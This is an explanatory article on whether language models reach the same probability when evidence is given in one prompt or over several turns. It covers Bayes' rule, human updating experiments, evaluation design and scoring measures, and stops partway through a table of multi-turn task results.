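# Giving language models evidence one piece at a time or all at once: effects on the accuracy and consistency of their beliefs

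## Two ways to give a model evidence, and why they should lead to the same belief

People use large language models to weigh evidence, for example to estimate the chance of a disease from test results or the chance that a company will default from a series of news reports. In batch presentation, all the evidence is in one prompt, and the model states its belief once, at the end. In sequential presentation, the evidence arrives in separate steps, and the model may or may not answer between them. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, both methods lead to the same probability, but language models often give different probabilities depending on which method is used.

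Here, a model's "belief" is the probability it states for each possible answer, or the probability it assigns to that answer's tokens (the word fragments it writes with). The term implies nothing about the model's inner states.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a patient with a fever and a cough has pneumonia at 10% before any test. Three results then come back: a high white-cell count, a shadow on the chest X-ray and a negative sputum culture. In the batch version, the doctor gives a model the 10% estimate and all three results in one prompt and asks for the probability of pneumonia. In the sequential version, the doctor first gives the model the 10% estimate and the cell count, and the model might answer 20%. The doctor then adds the X-ray in a second message and the culture in a third, and the model revises its answer each time. The model ends up with the same evidence about the same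 patient in both versions, so if its final answer is 45% in one and 70% in the other, the difference comes from the model rather than the patient's condition.

Models in use mostly get their evidence over many turns of conversation. But Jiang, Efroni and Samanta (2026) point out in *BayesBench* that most evaluations score a final answer in a single turn, so they don't examine how the model reached it.

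### Why both routes give one answer

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on a hypothesis H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. When a piece of evidence e arrives, the new odds are

$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\neg H\mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \neg H)}$$

Here P(H)/P(¬H) is the prior odds, the state of belief before the evidence. The fraction that multiplies it is the likelihood ratio: how many times as probable the evidence is if H is true as it would be if H were false. The result is the posterior odds. With several pieces of evidence, each brings its own likelihood ratio:

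$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

A sequential reasoner multiplies the prior odds by the first likelihood ratio, reports the result, multiplies that result by the next ratio, and so on. A batch reasoner multiplies all the ratios together, then multiplies the prior odds by the product. Both reach the same final odds because the grouping of factors doesn't change their product. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) write the rule in its sequential form for an assistant that learns a traveller's flight preferences over five rounds, in which the posterior after each round is the prior for the next.

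This example is small enough to check by hand. Two bags look alike, but one holds 70% red balls and the other 30%, and the rest are blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a fair coin, then draws three balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. The balls are red, red and blue, in that order. What is the chance that this is the mostly red bag?

A red ball has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, in favor of the mostly red bag, and a blue ball has the inverse, 3/7. The odds start at 1, rise to 7/3 after the first red ball and 49/9 after the second, then fall back to 7/3 after the blue ball. As probabilities, these are 0.50, 0.70, 0.845 and 0.70. The batch calculation treats the three draws as one event, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 from the mostly red bag and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 from the other. The ratio is again 7/3, which gives the same final probability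 of 0.70. If the blue ball had come first, the probabilities would have been 0.50, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The order of the draws affects only the intermediate probabilities. The final probability, which Bayes' rule gives for the stated prior and evidence, is called the reference posterior.

Agreement between the two routes does not prove that the answer is right. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, characterized all the rules for revising beliefs whose result does not depend on how one divides up the evidence, and some of them overreact or underreact to news. For example, a reasoner who takes the square root of every likelihood ratio before multiplying underreacts. Given red, red, blue one at a time, this reasoner moves from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70 and then 0.60. Given all three at once, the reasoner also reaches 0.60, which is consistent but below the correct 0.70.

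Under another rule that looks just as harmless, the reasoner moves only halfway at each update from the old probability to the one Bayes' rule would give. The batch answer is then 0.60, but the one-at-a-time answer is 0.588. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, cite this sort of averaging as a case where the last belief is no longer a safe summary of the earlier evidence. The gap is tiny after three draws, but it comes from overly cautious updating alone, without any forgetting or distraction. Comparing batch with sequential answers therefore tests consistency, while comparing either with the reference posterior tests accuracy.

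### When the equality needs care

The bag problem is unusually simple because the draws are independent once you know which bag they come from. Test results are rarely independent in this way, even once you know whether the patient is ill. Suppose a patient's odds of having a disease are 1 to 9, and a positive blood test is nine times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. One positive result brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The laboratory then runs the same sample again. If the errors come from something in the sample, the rerun will repeat the first result whether or not the patient is ill. Given the first result, the rerun has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the belief should stay at 50%. Counting the rerun as new evidence would multiply the odds by nine again and wrongly raise the belief to 90%.

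The general formula handles this. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes sequential updating with the chain rule of probability, in which the likelihood of each observation is conditional on the hypothesis and on every earlier observation:

$$P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid H) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i\mid H, e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})$$

The two routes should therefore lead to the same belief even when the observations are dependent, provided the reasoner still knows what the earlier observations were. A model with both blood results in its prompt can notice that they came from the same sample, but a model given only "50%" and "positive" cannot. A model can also count the same evidence twice when one report reaches it through several messengers. Engineers call this problem data incest, and *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) studies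 it in chains of relayed reports.

Order can also be part of the evidence. Monthly tumor marker readings of 10, 20 and 40 suggest a growing tumor, while 40, 20 and 10 suggest that treatment is working. A batch prompt that keeps the dates preserves this information, but one that shuffles the readings without dates changes the evidence, so a different answer is correct.

The last complication matters most for systems that pass a belief from one step to the next. In the bag problem, someone who has seen one red ball and someone who has seen red, red, blue are both at 0.70, and another red ball takes both to 0.845. Neither needs to look back at the earlier draws, because the last belief holds everything needed from them. This property is called prior sufficiency. A single probability is enough when there are two fixed hypotheses and the draws are independent.

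With a coin of unknown bias, passing on only the probability that the next toss lands heads is not enough. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, which is 0.5 in both cases. One more head raises it to 0.60 for the short record and 0.51 for the long one. The 0.5 was correct for the next toss, but it left out how much evidence it was based on. Passing on the counts, or the whole probability distribution over biases, would have restored prior sufficiency.

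Li and colleagues also measured this missing quantity in nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and used the size of the change in its belief to calculate how many new tosses the old belief was worth. An ideal reasoner would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists every outcome or only gives the totals. The models gave 64 listed outcomes the weight of between 20 and 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and gave the totals alone the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. So a summary can change how a model responds to the next piece of evidence even when it leaves out nothing that matters mathematically.

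### Five formats that go by two names

"Sequential" covers several arrangements that differ in what the model can read when it gives its final answer. The table shows them for the sequence red, red, blue, with the beliefs an ideal reasoner would state. Every prompt, including the belief-only one, also describes the two bags.

| Format | What the model can read at the final question | Beliefs it stated on the way |
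|---|---|---|
| Batch presentation | All three draws, in one prompt | None |
| Fresh cumulative prompt | All three draws, in one new prompt | 0.70 and 0.845, both out of view |
| Split turns without answers | All three draws, spread over three turns | None |
| Stepwise updating | All three draws, over three turns, with its own earlier answers | 0.70 and 0.845, both in view |
| Belief-only updating | The number 0.845 and the latest draw, blue | 0.70 and 0.845, only the latter in view |

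An ideal reasoner answers 0.70 in every row, but for a language model the rows are different tasks. The final fresh cumulative prompt can match the batch prompt word for word, and then the two answers can differ only because models choose their words partly at random. The fresh prompts add a record of the model's belief at each stage, uninfluenced by its earlier answers. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) similarly tracks models over growing lists of observations, alongside a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves. Unlike the language model, the Gaussian process always reached the same final state from the same data.

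Splitting the draws over turns, with no answers between them, changes little besides the layout of the conversation. Stepwise updating also shows the model its own earlier answers, so it might stay near 0.845 when the evidence supports 0.70. Belief-only updating gives the model a number in place of the earlier draws. If a study finds a gap between batch presentation and stepwise updating, that comparison alone can't show whether the turns or the earlier answers caused it. In a problem like the coin of unknown bias, a gap under belief-only updating may not be the model's error, because the number it received doesn't contain enough information for anyone to update correctly.

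The same name is often used for a different situation, in which the model chooses what evidence to collect. For example, a model acting as a doctor might choose which test to order next. Two runs can then collect different results, and two sensible reasoners with different results should disagree. Any difference between such a run and a batch prompt reflects both skill at choosing tests and skill at interpreting them, so none of the five formats includes this situation.

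### People given the same choice of formats

Human beings do not pass this test reliably either. Agranov and Reshidi (2026), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, ran an online experiment with 1,202 people, about 100 in each of twelve treatments, who each played 20 rounds. A project was equally likely to be a success or a failure, and in the treatments that matter here two tests of known accuracy gave evidence about it. The analysis concentrates on cases where the more accurate test pointed to failure and the less accurate one to success. Some participants got both results together. Others got one, stated a belief, and then got the other. These were the average stated probabilities of success, in percent:

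| | Tests 85% and 80% accurate | Tests 95% and 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 41.38 | 22.97 |
| Both results together | 41.65 | 33.39 |
| More accurate test first | 60.89 | 63.70 |
| Less accurate test first | 31.70 | 25.04 |

In the easier problem, people who saw both results at once were almost exactly right on average. People who saw them in turn gave too much weight to the last one (a recency effect). Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier result stayed on the screen. Misunderstanding a single test doesn't explain it either, because the median answer after the first result alone matched Bayes' rule in all four sequential groups. Some people appear to have ignored the first result entirely, which the overall averages don't show. In the *Online Appendix* (2026) by Agranov and Reshidi, individual averages under sequential presentation cluster around the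 value a person would reach by doing so.

In the harder problem, the group that saw the less accurate test first came closer to Bayes' rule than the group that saw everything at once. Agranov and Reshidi attribute this to two errors: people underweight a very accurate test when they must combine it with a weaker one, and they overweight whatever they saw last. When the accurate test comes last, these errors partly cancel. Anyone who scored only the final beliefs would mistakenly credit the sequential format with better reasoning.

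People may also change their beliefs more when they see evidence all at once. Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues, in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, showed 930 US residents made-up study results about psychological hypotheses and found more belief change when the results were presented together than in sequence. However, they measured the amount of change, and a larger change doesn't always make a belief more accurate.

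Prior sufficiency needs a separate test, which Sarnoff (2025) ran in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*. Participants, 60 in each of four treatments, saw four cards drawn with replacement from one of two decks and stated their belief about which deck it was after each card. The screen showed all the cards so far but hid the participant's earlier answers. This is similar to giving a model a fresh cumulative prompt, except that people remember their earlier answers. The same participants then did one-shot problems, each with a numerical prior and a single card. Sarnoff could therefore compare how a participant responded to the same card after reaching a belief of, for example, 70% on their own and after being given 70% as the prior. If only the last belief matters, the two answers should agree.

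Participants' beliefs in the two tasks didn't match. When the cards pointed to the right deck 60% of the time and the last card agreed with the majority, beliefs were 3.8 percentage points higher in the sequential task than in the one-shot problems after three cards, and 6.9 points higher after four. With 80% cards, the four-card gap was 13.6 points, and 16.4 when the last card went against the majority. The one-shot problems always came second, which might have affected the answers, but a comparison between separate groups, one of which started from a stated prior in place of the first card, was also evidence against prior sufficiency. Order effects were less widespread and appeared in only a quarter to a third of participants. The average sequential belief in the 60% treatment was still close to correct. It was 58% after three cards, where Bayes' rule gives 60%, and 68.7% after four, where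 Bayes' rule gives 69%. Participants seem to have used the whole record of cards, mostly without losing much accuracy.

Kang and colleagues also asked people which format they would choose. Their 860 participants first judged draws from two bags, one with six red balls and four blue, the other with the colors reversed. Later they saw some of those problems again in two forms. One gave their own earlier belief without the draws, like belief-only updating in a model. The other gave the original prior and draws without their belief, like a fresh cumulative prompt. Of the 427 people who also had to account for a new ball, 68% preferred the form with the draws, seemingly because they distrusted their own arithmetic: 76% of those people would have swapped the draws for the correct Bayesian posterior.

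Participants' preference for rereading the draws did not correspond to any gain in accuracy. Only 8% were equally accurate in both forms, and the rest split about evenly between those who did better with the draws and those who did better with their own stated belief. People came closer to the right answer when they started from the Bayesian posterior than when they used either their own belief or the draws.

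## Setting up a fair comparison and scoring it

Agranov and Reshidi needed separate groups of people for each format, because people remember a project they have already judged. A language model without a memory feature starts every conversation fresh, so a researcher can give it the same case in every format and compare the answers case by case. If nothing else changes, any difference comes from the format. To ensure this, the researcher fixes the evidence and its wording, chooses the formats, picks a reference, and decides how to ask for the belief. The researcher then repeats the runs over several orders and samples and scores them in pairs.

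### Fixing the evidence and its wording

Both versions should contain the same pieces of evidence in the same words. This takes care, because each message in a conversation needs a lead-in that an item in a list doesn't. In the coin-tossing task from Samanta and colleagues' *BayesBench*, the single prompt lists all the tosses in brackets, while the conversation introduces each one with "The flip was:". Both versions end with the same running total of heads and tails and the same question. Including the total is fair because the model doesn't have to count in either version, but it also lets the model answer from the last message alone. A researcher who wants to know whether a model keeps track of earlier evidence should leave the total out of both versions.

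The words that introduce new evidence can change a model's answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The new sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The main tests covered 15 model configurations, each on 120 or 240 scenes. With the "learned" wording, the models' probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. The "someone said" wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. Jhang found no reliable reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

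In all seven configurations that Jhang checked, more answers moved in the wrong direction after "someone said" than after "learned", so the models weren't simply giving hearsay less weight. One scene shows college football players during a game, and the new sentence is that the players are all ten years old. A Gemma model with 26 billion parameters started at 80%, fell to 0% with the "learned" wording and rose to 100% with "someone said", apparently because it dismissed the claim. A sequential test that introduces later evidence with "the user reports that" therefore doesn't contain the same evidence as a batch prompt that lists it as fact.

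Familiar content is another problem, because a model may know things about it that the prompt doesn't mention. In a film-rating prediction task, Samanta and colleagues replaced the titles with labels such as "Item 14" so that the model had to rely on the ratings in the prompt.

### Choosing the formats

To find the cause of a gap between batch presentation and stepwise updating, a researcher also tests the formats in between. Comparing batch presentation with split turns without answers isolates the effect of the layout. Comparing those split turns with stepwise updating isolates the effect of the model's own answers, and comparing stepwise with belief-only updating isolates the effect of losing the earlier evidence.

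"Multi-turn" can refer to more than one of these formats. In BayesBench, the coin task puts the neutral reply "Noted." between tosses, so it uses split turns without answers. The film task puts the model's own latest guess about the type of viewer between pieces of evidence, so it uses stepwise updating.

The number of pieces per message also matters. Samanta and colleagues gave a small Qwen model between one and a hundred tosses per message and found that its error was lowest at five or ten, which they would have missed by testing only the two extremes.

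### Choosing a reference

Three standards can be used to judge which format gives the better answer: an exact posterior, a posterior computed from the model's own prior and likelihoods, and the known outcome.

Researchers can calculate an exact posterior when they write the rules that generate the evidence, as with the two bags of balls, and use it to measure the direction and size of an error on a single case. But few real problems have known likelihoods, and a model that handles colored balls well may handle news reports badly. The reference must also use the same information as the model. In the film task, the reference used each viewer type's full distribution of ratings for every film, while the prompt gave only the averages. Samanta and colleagues therefore treated the reference as an upper bound and expected some gap between it and the model's results.

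When the posterior has no exact formula, simulation can closely approximate it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this for the harder version of an invented protein-classification task. The language models they tested also chose which experiments to run. To judge the updating alone, they applied Bayes' rule to the results the model had collected. They also let a separate Bayesian agent choose its own experiments, as a benchmark for overall performance.

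When the likelihoods of the evidence aren't known, the researcher can ask the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, then combine these with Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models defer to users' opinions, calculates its reference from the model's stated prior. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, likewise compare a model's stated posterior with the correct update of its prior.

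This kind of reference tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong. If a model thinks the two bags hold 60% and 40% red balls, when they actually hold 70% and 30%, it can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still end at 0.60 for red, red, blue instead of 0.70. Any noise in the model's stated prior and likelihoods also carries over into the reference.

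*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adapts a related check for language models, based on the law of iterated expectation. Under this law, the current belief should equal the average of the beliefs that could follow the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is. In the bag problem, one draw leads to 0.70 or 0.30 with equal probability, and these average to the starting 0.50.

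Most real forecasting questions can be scored only against the outcome. A good score reflects knowledge as well as good updating, and a single case is little evidence of how well a model updates. After draws of red, red, blue, 0.70 is the right probability that the bag is mostly red, even if it turns out to be mostly blue. Outcomes can also favor a model that breaks Bayes' rule. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that non-Bayesian updates often did better on the task, which they attribute to errors in the models' underlying picture of the world.

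Jhang's scenes specify only the direction in which a belief should move, so the study can't show whether the models changed their beliefs too much or too little.

### Asking for the belief

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a number. This works with any model, including those whose makers don't release token probabilities, and it lets the model reason before it answers. But the numbers are coarse. In Jhang's study, between 16% and 29% of the new sentences didn't change the answers of two small models at all. Many answers were also near 0% or 100%, and a model that starts at 100% can't go higher when it gets supporting evidence.

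One remedy is to ask the model for five estimates, each with a weight, and take the weighted average. Jhang compared this with asking for a single estimate. The table shows the first three configurations Jhang tested. An answer is "extreme" if it is at most 5% or at least 95%, and "movement" is the average change in the expected direction.

| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
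| Extreme answers, one estimate | 29.6% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| Extreme answers, five estimates | 4.3% | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Movement, one estimate | 18.6 points | 20.0 points | 25.3 points |
| Movement, five estimates | 10.7 points | 6.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers in all 15 configurations, but it also made the small models respond much less to the evidence. Across the 15, the change in movement ranged from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.5. In 14 configurations, movement was greatest when Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, smaller with the weighted average, and smallest with the plain average. A researcher should therefore use the same method of asking for estimates and the same method of combining them in every format, and choose both before seeing the results.

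The alternative is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) argues for this because sampled answers alone make it hard to distinguish a change in belief from sampling noise. Token probabilities also avoid the rounding problem, but they don't measure quite the same thing as stated answers. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without using the same information in its next-token probabilities.

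Token probabilities are also hard to interpret after a model has reasoned in writing. When Jhang asked gpt-4.1-mini for five weighted estimates, in 76% of calls the model seems to have drafted the numbers in prose and then copied them into its final answer. The probability of a copied number is close to 1, no matter how unsure the model was when it first wrote that number.

To get token probabilities for a fixed set of options, Samanta and colleagues labeled the options A, B and so on and read the probability of each letter. Models may favor a letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers repeated the question with the options rotated through every position and averaged the results. With two options, the estimate for heads is

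$$\hat p(\text{heads}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(\text{A} \mid \text{A = heads}) + p(\text{B} \mid \text{B = heads})\,\right]$$

Suppose a model's belief in heads is 0.70, but it adds 0.06 to the probability of whichever option is labeled A and subtracts 0.06 from B. It gives heads 0.76 as option A and 0.64 as option B, which average to 0.70. With more options, the biases across positions still sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so they cancel when each option appears once in every position. Five options need only five questions, rather than the 120 needed to cover every order. The cancellation is exact only if the bias at each position is the same at every level of belief, which can't be true near 0 or 1.

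The researcher must also decide whether to ask related questions in one conversation or several. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone with those probabilities would accept but that guarantee a loss. For example, a model is open to a Dutch book if it gives a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained such a contradiction for almost every model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

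Separate conversations are a stricter test of consistency, because the model can't adjust a later answer to match an earlier one. For this reason, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran the model separately for each prior, likelihood and posterior in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* But some of the resulting inconsistency is unrelated to how the model handles evidence. Fresh cumulative prompts put each question in a separate conversation, while stepwise updating puts them all in one, and that alone could make one format look more consistent than the other.

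### Repeating the runs and pairing them

Three draws of red, red and blue have only three distinct orders, and a researcher can run them all. Ten different pieces of evidence have more than 3.6 million orders, so the researcher has to sample. Also running each sampled order in reverse makes every piece appear early as often as it appears late. Dated readings should keep their dates in every order.

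Each prompt also needs repeating, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Jhang repeated the questions about 20 scenes. Two single estimates for the same question differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. A single answer from either of the two small models is therefore too noisy to interpret.

Scoring runs in pairs, with both formats on the same case, removes another source of noise. Some cases are simply harder or more clear-cut than others, and subtracting one answer from the other removes whatever the case contributes to both. Jhang used the same idea within each scene. With p₀ as the starting probability, and p₊ and p₋ as the probabilities after the supporting and opposing sentences, the average movement is

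$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{+} - p_0) + (p_0 - p_{-})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{+} - p_{-})$$

The starting probability and its noise cancel out. The researcher should count each case as one observation when calculating the margin of error, however many times it was run, because ten repeats of one case provide little information about other cases.

### The measures

Below, p(h) is the model's final probability for hypothesis h, and p\*(h) is the reference posterior. Total variation distance adds up the differences over all the hypotheses and halves the sum:

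$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h \left|\,p(h) - p^*(h)\,\right|$$

It runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. Absolute error compares only the averages of the two distributions:

$$\text{AE} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[X] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[X]\,\right|$$

Here X is the quantity being estimated, such as a star rating or, for a yes-or-no question, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two measures are equal when there are only two hypotheses, but they can differ completely when there are more. For example, if the model is certain of three stars and the reference is split evenly between one star and five, both average three stars, so the absolute error is 0 while the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Absolute error is still useful when the model gives only one number, as in the coin task of Samanta and colleagues.

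The Brier score compares the probability with the outcome o, which is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better, and over many cases a forecaster gets the best average by stating the correct probability.

Imran and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which examines changes in belief rather than final beliefs. For two rival hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and a piece of evidence e, the expected change is the log of the model's own likelihood ratio, and the observed change is the shift in its log-odds:

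$$\Delta_{\text{exp}} = \log\frac{P(e\mid h_1)}{P(e\mid h_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{obs}} = \log\frac{P(h_1\mid e)}{P(h_2\mid e)} - \log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected changes over many pairs and pieces of evidence. Imran and colleagues suspect that error-based measures can penalize models for making more confident predictions, a problem that correlation avoids. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that always makes half the expected change gets a perfect 1. They therefore also report the slope of observed on expected changes, which should be 1 and was lower in every model they tested.

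The information processing gap, which Chen and colleagues apply to language models, comes from the statistician Arnold Zellner. Zellner treated the prior and the likelihood as information going in and the new belief as information coming out, and asked how much a rule for revising beliefs loses or invents on the way. In the form that *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) gives for Zellner's criterion, with sums in place of integrals,

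$$\text{IPG} = \sum_h p(h)\,\log\!\left[\frac{p(h)}{P(h)}\cdot\frac{P(e)}{P(e\mid h)}\right] = \sum_h p(h)\,\log\frac{p(h)}{p^*(h)}$$

The second form follows because P(h)P(e|h)/P(e) is the Bayesian posterior. This form is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when the model gives the Bayesian posterior, although *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) notes that this result depends on the chosen measure of information. Filbry and colleagues swap p and p\*, which penalizes a model more for nearly ruling out a hypothesis that the evidence still supports.

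The last two measures need no reference. For a yes-or-no question, they are

$$\text{batch–sequential gap} = p_{\text{seq}} - p_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \text{order gap} = \max_{\sigma} p_{\sigma} - \min_{\sigma} p_{\sigma}$$

where σ runs over the orders tested. With more than two hypotheses, the total variation distance between two of the model's own answers can replace the subtraction.

### Three faulty models on the same draws

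A hypothetical model that gradually discounts its old beliefs shows how the measures differ. After each draw, it multiplies its current log-odds by 0.8, then adds the correct log likelihood ratio for the new ball. A red ball adds 0.847, the natural log of 7/3, and a blue ball subtracts the same amount.

| Draw | Log-odds | Probability | | Draw | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
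| Red | 0.847 | 0.700 | | Blue | −0.847 | 0.300 |
| Red | 0.8 × 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.525 | 0.821 | | Red | 0.8 × (−0.847) + 0.847 = 0.169 | 0.542 |
| Blue | 0.8 × 1.525 − 0.847 = 0.373 | 0.592 | | Red | 0.8 × 0.169 + 0.847 = 0.983 | 0.728 |

By the end, the first draw counts for 64% of its proper weight, the second for 80% and the last for 100%. In batch presentation, the model treats the three draws as one piece of evidence. It starts from log-odds of zero, so it has nothing to discount and gives the correct 0.70.

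The next table compares it with two other faulty models. The "half-strength" model is the earlier reasoner that takes the square root of every likelihood ratio, which halves its logarithm. The "wrong bags" model updates perfectly but treats the bags as holding 60% and 40% red balls. Its information processing gap and coherence coefficient use its own likelihoods. All values are for red, red, blue unless the row says otherwise.

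| | Discounting | Half-strength | Wrong bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief | 0.592 | 0.604 | 0.600 |
| Final belief, blue first | 0.728 | 0.604 | 0.600 |
| Total variation distance or absolute error | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| Long-run Brier score (0.210 is best) | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.220 |
| Coherence coefficient, both orders | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope, both orders | 1.085 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Information processing gap | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0 |
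| Batch–sequential gap | −0.108 | 0 | 0 |
| Order gap | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |

All three models end near 0.60, about equally far from the reference posterior. Only the order gap and the batch–sequential gap distinguish the discounting model from the other two. The coherence coefficient is barely affected by that model's error, because each change is in the right direction and close to the right size. The slope identifies the half-strength model. The model with the wrong bags passes every test of consistency, and its error shows up only in a comparison with the true posterior or with outcomes.

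The choice of order can also hide a fault. If the researcher had tested only blue, red, red, the discounting model would have been just 0.028 from the correct answer. Scoring against a single outcome is even less reliable. If the bag is the mostly red one, the incorrect 0.728 gets a Brier score of 0.074, better than the 0.090 for the correct 0.70. The correct answer scores better on average, but a researcher would need about 290 cases like this one for the average difference in Brier score between 0.592 and 0.70 to reach twice its standard error.

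The information processing gap depends on where the calculation starts. The table's figure of 0.026 is measured from the original 50% prior to the final belief. If each update instead starts from the model's last stated belief, the gaps are 0, 0.002 and 0.011, which sum to half that figure. This method scores each update separately, so it doesn't count errors carried over from earlier steps again.

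### Other causes of a gap

Even with matched evidence, a sequential run differs from a batch prompt in ways that have little to do with belief updating, and each of these confounds has its own control.

| Confound | How it could produce a gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Extra messages and replies make the relevant evidence harder to find | Add neutral text to the batch prompt until the lengths match |
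| Repeated questioning | The model may take a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong | Repeat the question without new evidence and see if the answer changes |
| Early forced answers | The model commits itself before it has most of the evidence | Keep the same turns, with a neutral reply in place of each answer |
| Missing evidence | Earlier pieces are no longer in view at the final question | Restate all the evidence at the final question |
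| Sampling noise | The same prompt gives different answers on different runs | Run each format more than once and compare the gap with the difference between identical runs |

To record intermediate beliefs without causing the problems of repeated questions or early answers, a researcher can copy the conversation at each stage, ask the question in the copy, and continue the original without it. In their coin task, Samanta and colleagues similarly read the token probabilities at each stage but continue the conversation with "Noted." instead of the model's answer.

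Early answers also complicate the comparison for models that reason before they reply. If the batch prompt allows a long chain of reasoning but each sequential step allows only a number, the experiment partly compares reasoning with no reasoning. The researcher should apply the same rule about reasoning at every question and report how much reasoning each format used in total, since a model asked three questions has three chances to reason.

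Sampling noise is especially misleading when a study reports the average size of the gap without its sign. Suppose a model's answers to a given prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Even if the format has no effect, a batch answer and a sequential answer will differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. Qwen3-8B's answers differed by 9.6 points when Jhang repeated identical prompts, so a 10-point average difference between its batch and sequential answers would be almost no evidence of a format effect.

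Signed gaps avoid this problem because the noise averages out, but real effects in opposite directions also cancel. Over the three orders of the draws, the discounting model's batch–sequential gaps are −0.108, −0.029 and +0.028. These average −0.036, while their absolute values average 0.055. A study should therefore report both averages, along with the average difference between identical runs.

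## Comparing task accuracy

Most comparisons of batch and sequential presentation score finished work, such as a program or a diagnosis, as right or wrong, rather than asking the model for a probability. Accuracy is a coarse measure of belief, because a model that puts pneumonia at 51% and one that puts it at 95% both diagnose pneumonia. But researchers can measure accuracy on realistic tasks where nobody knows the reference posterior, and on those tasks it often differs greatly between the two presentations.

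### Splitting an instruction over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They took about 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks from existing benchmarks and split each instruction into pieces. One original is a school math problem that asks how much profit Josh made after buying a house for $80,000 and putting $50,000 into repairs, which raised its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first says only that Josh sold a home and asks for the profit, then gives the purchase price, the repair bill and the rise in value in separate messages. The first piece always states the goal, and the order of the others should not change the meaning.

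A language model drafted the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them by hand. They dropped an instruction if models scored below 80% of the original score when its pieces were joined in one prompt.

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it revealed at most one piece of the instruction, lightly reworded and chosen to fit what the tested model had just said. The tested model could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer, but it wasn't told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, and the model was scored on its best attempt. It had only one attempt when the whole instruction came in one prompt, so the scoring favored the conversations.

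The models still did much worse in conversation. The table shows the average score for each task, on a scale of 0 to 100, across all the models that did it. The first four tasks are pass-or-fail, and the last two have graded scores.

| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces joined in one prompt | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
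| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School math | 87 | 86 | 60 |
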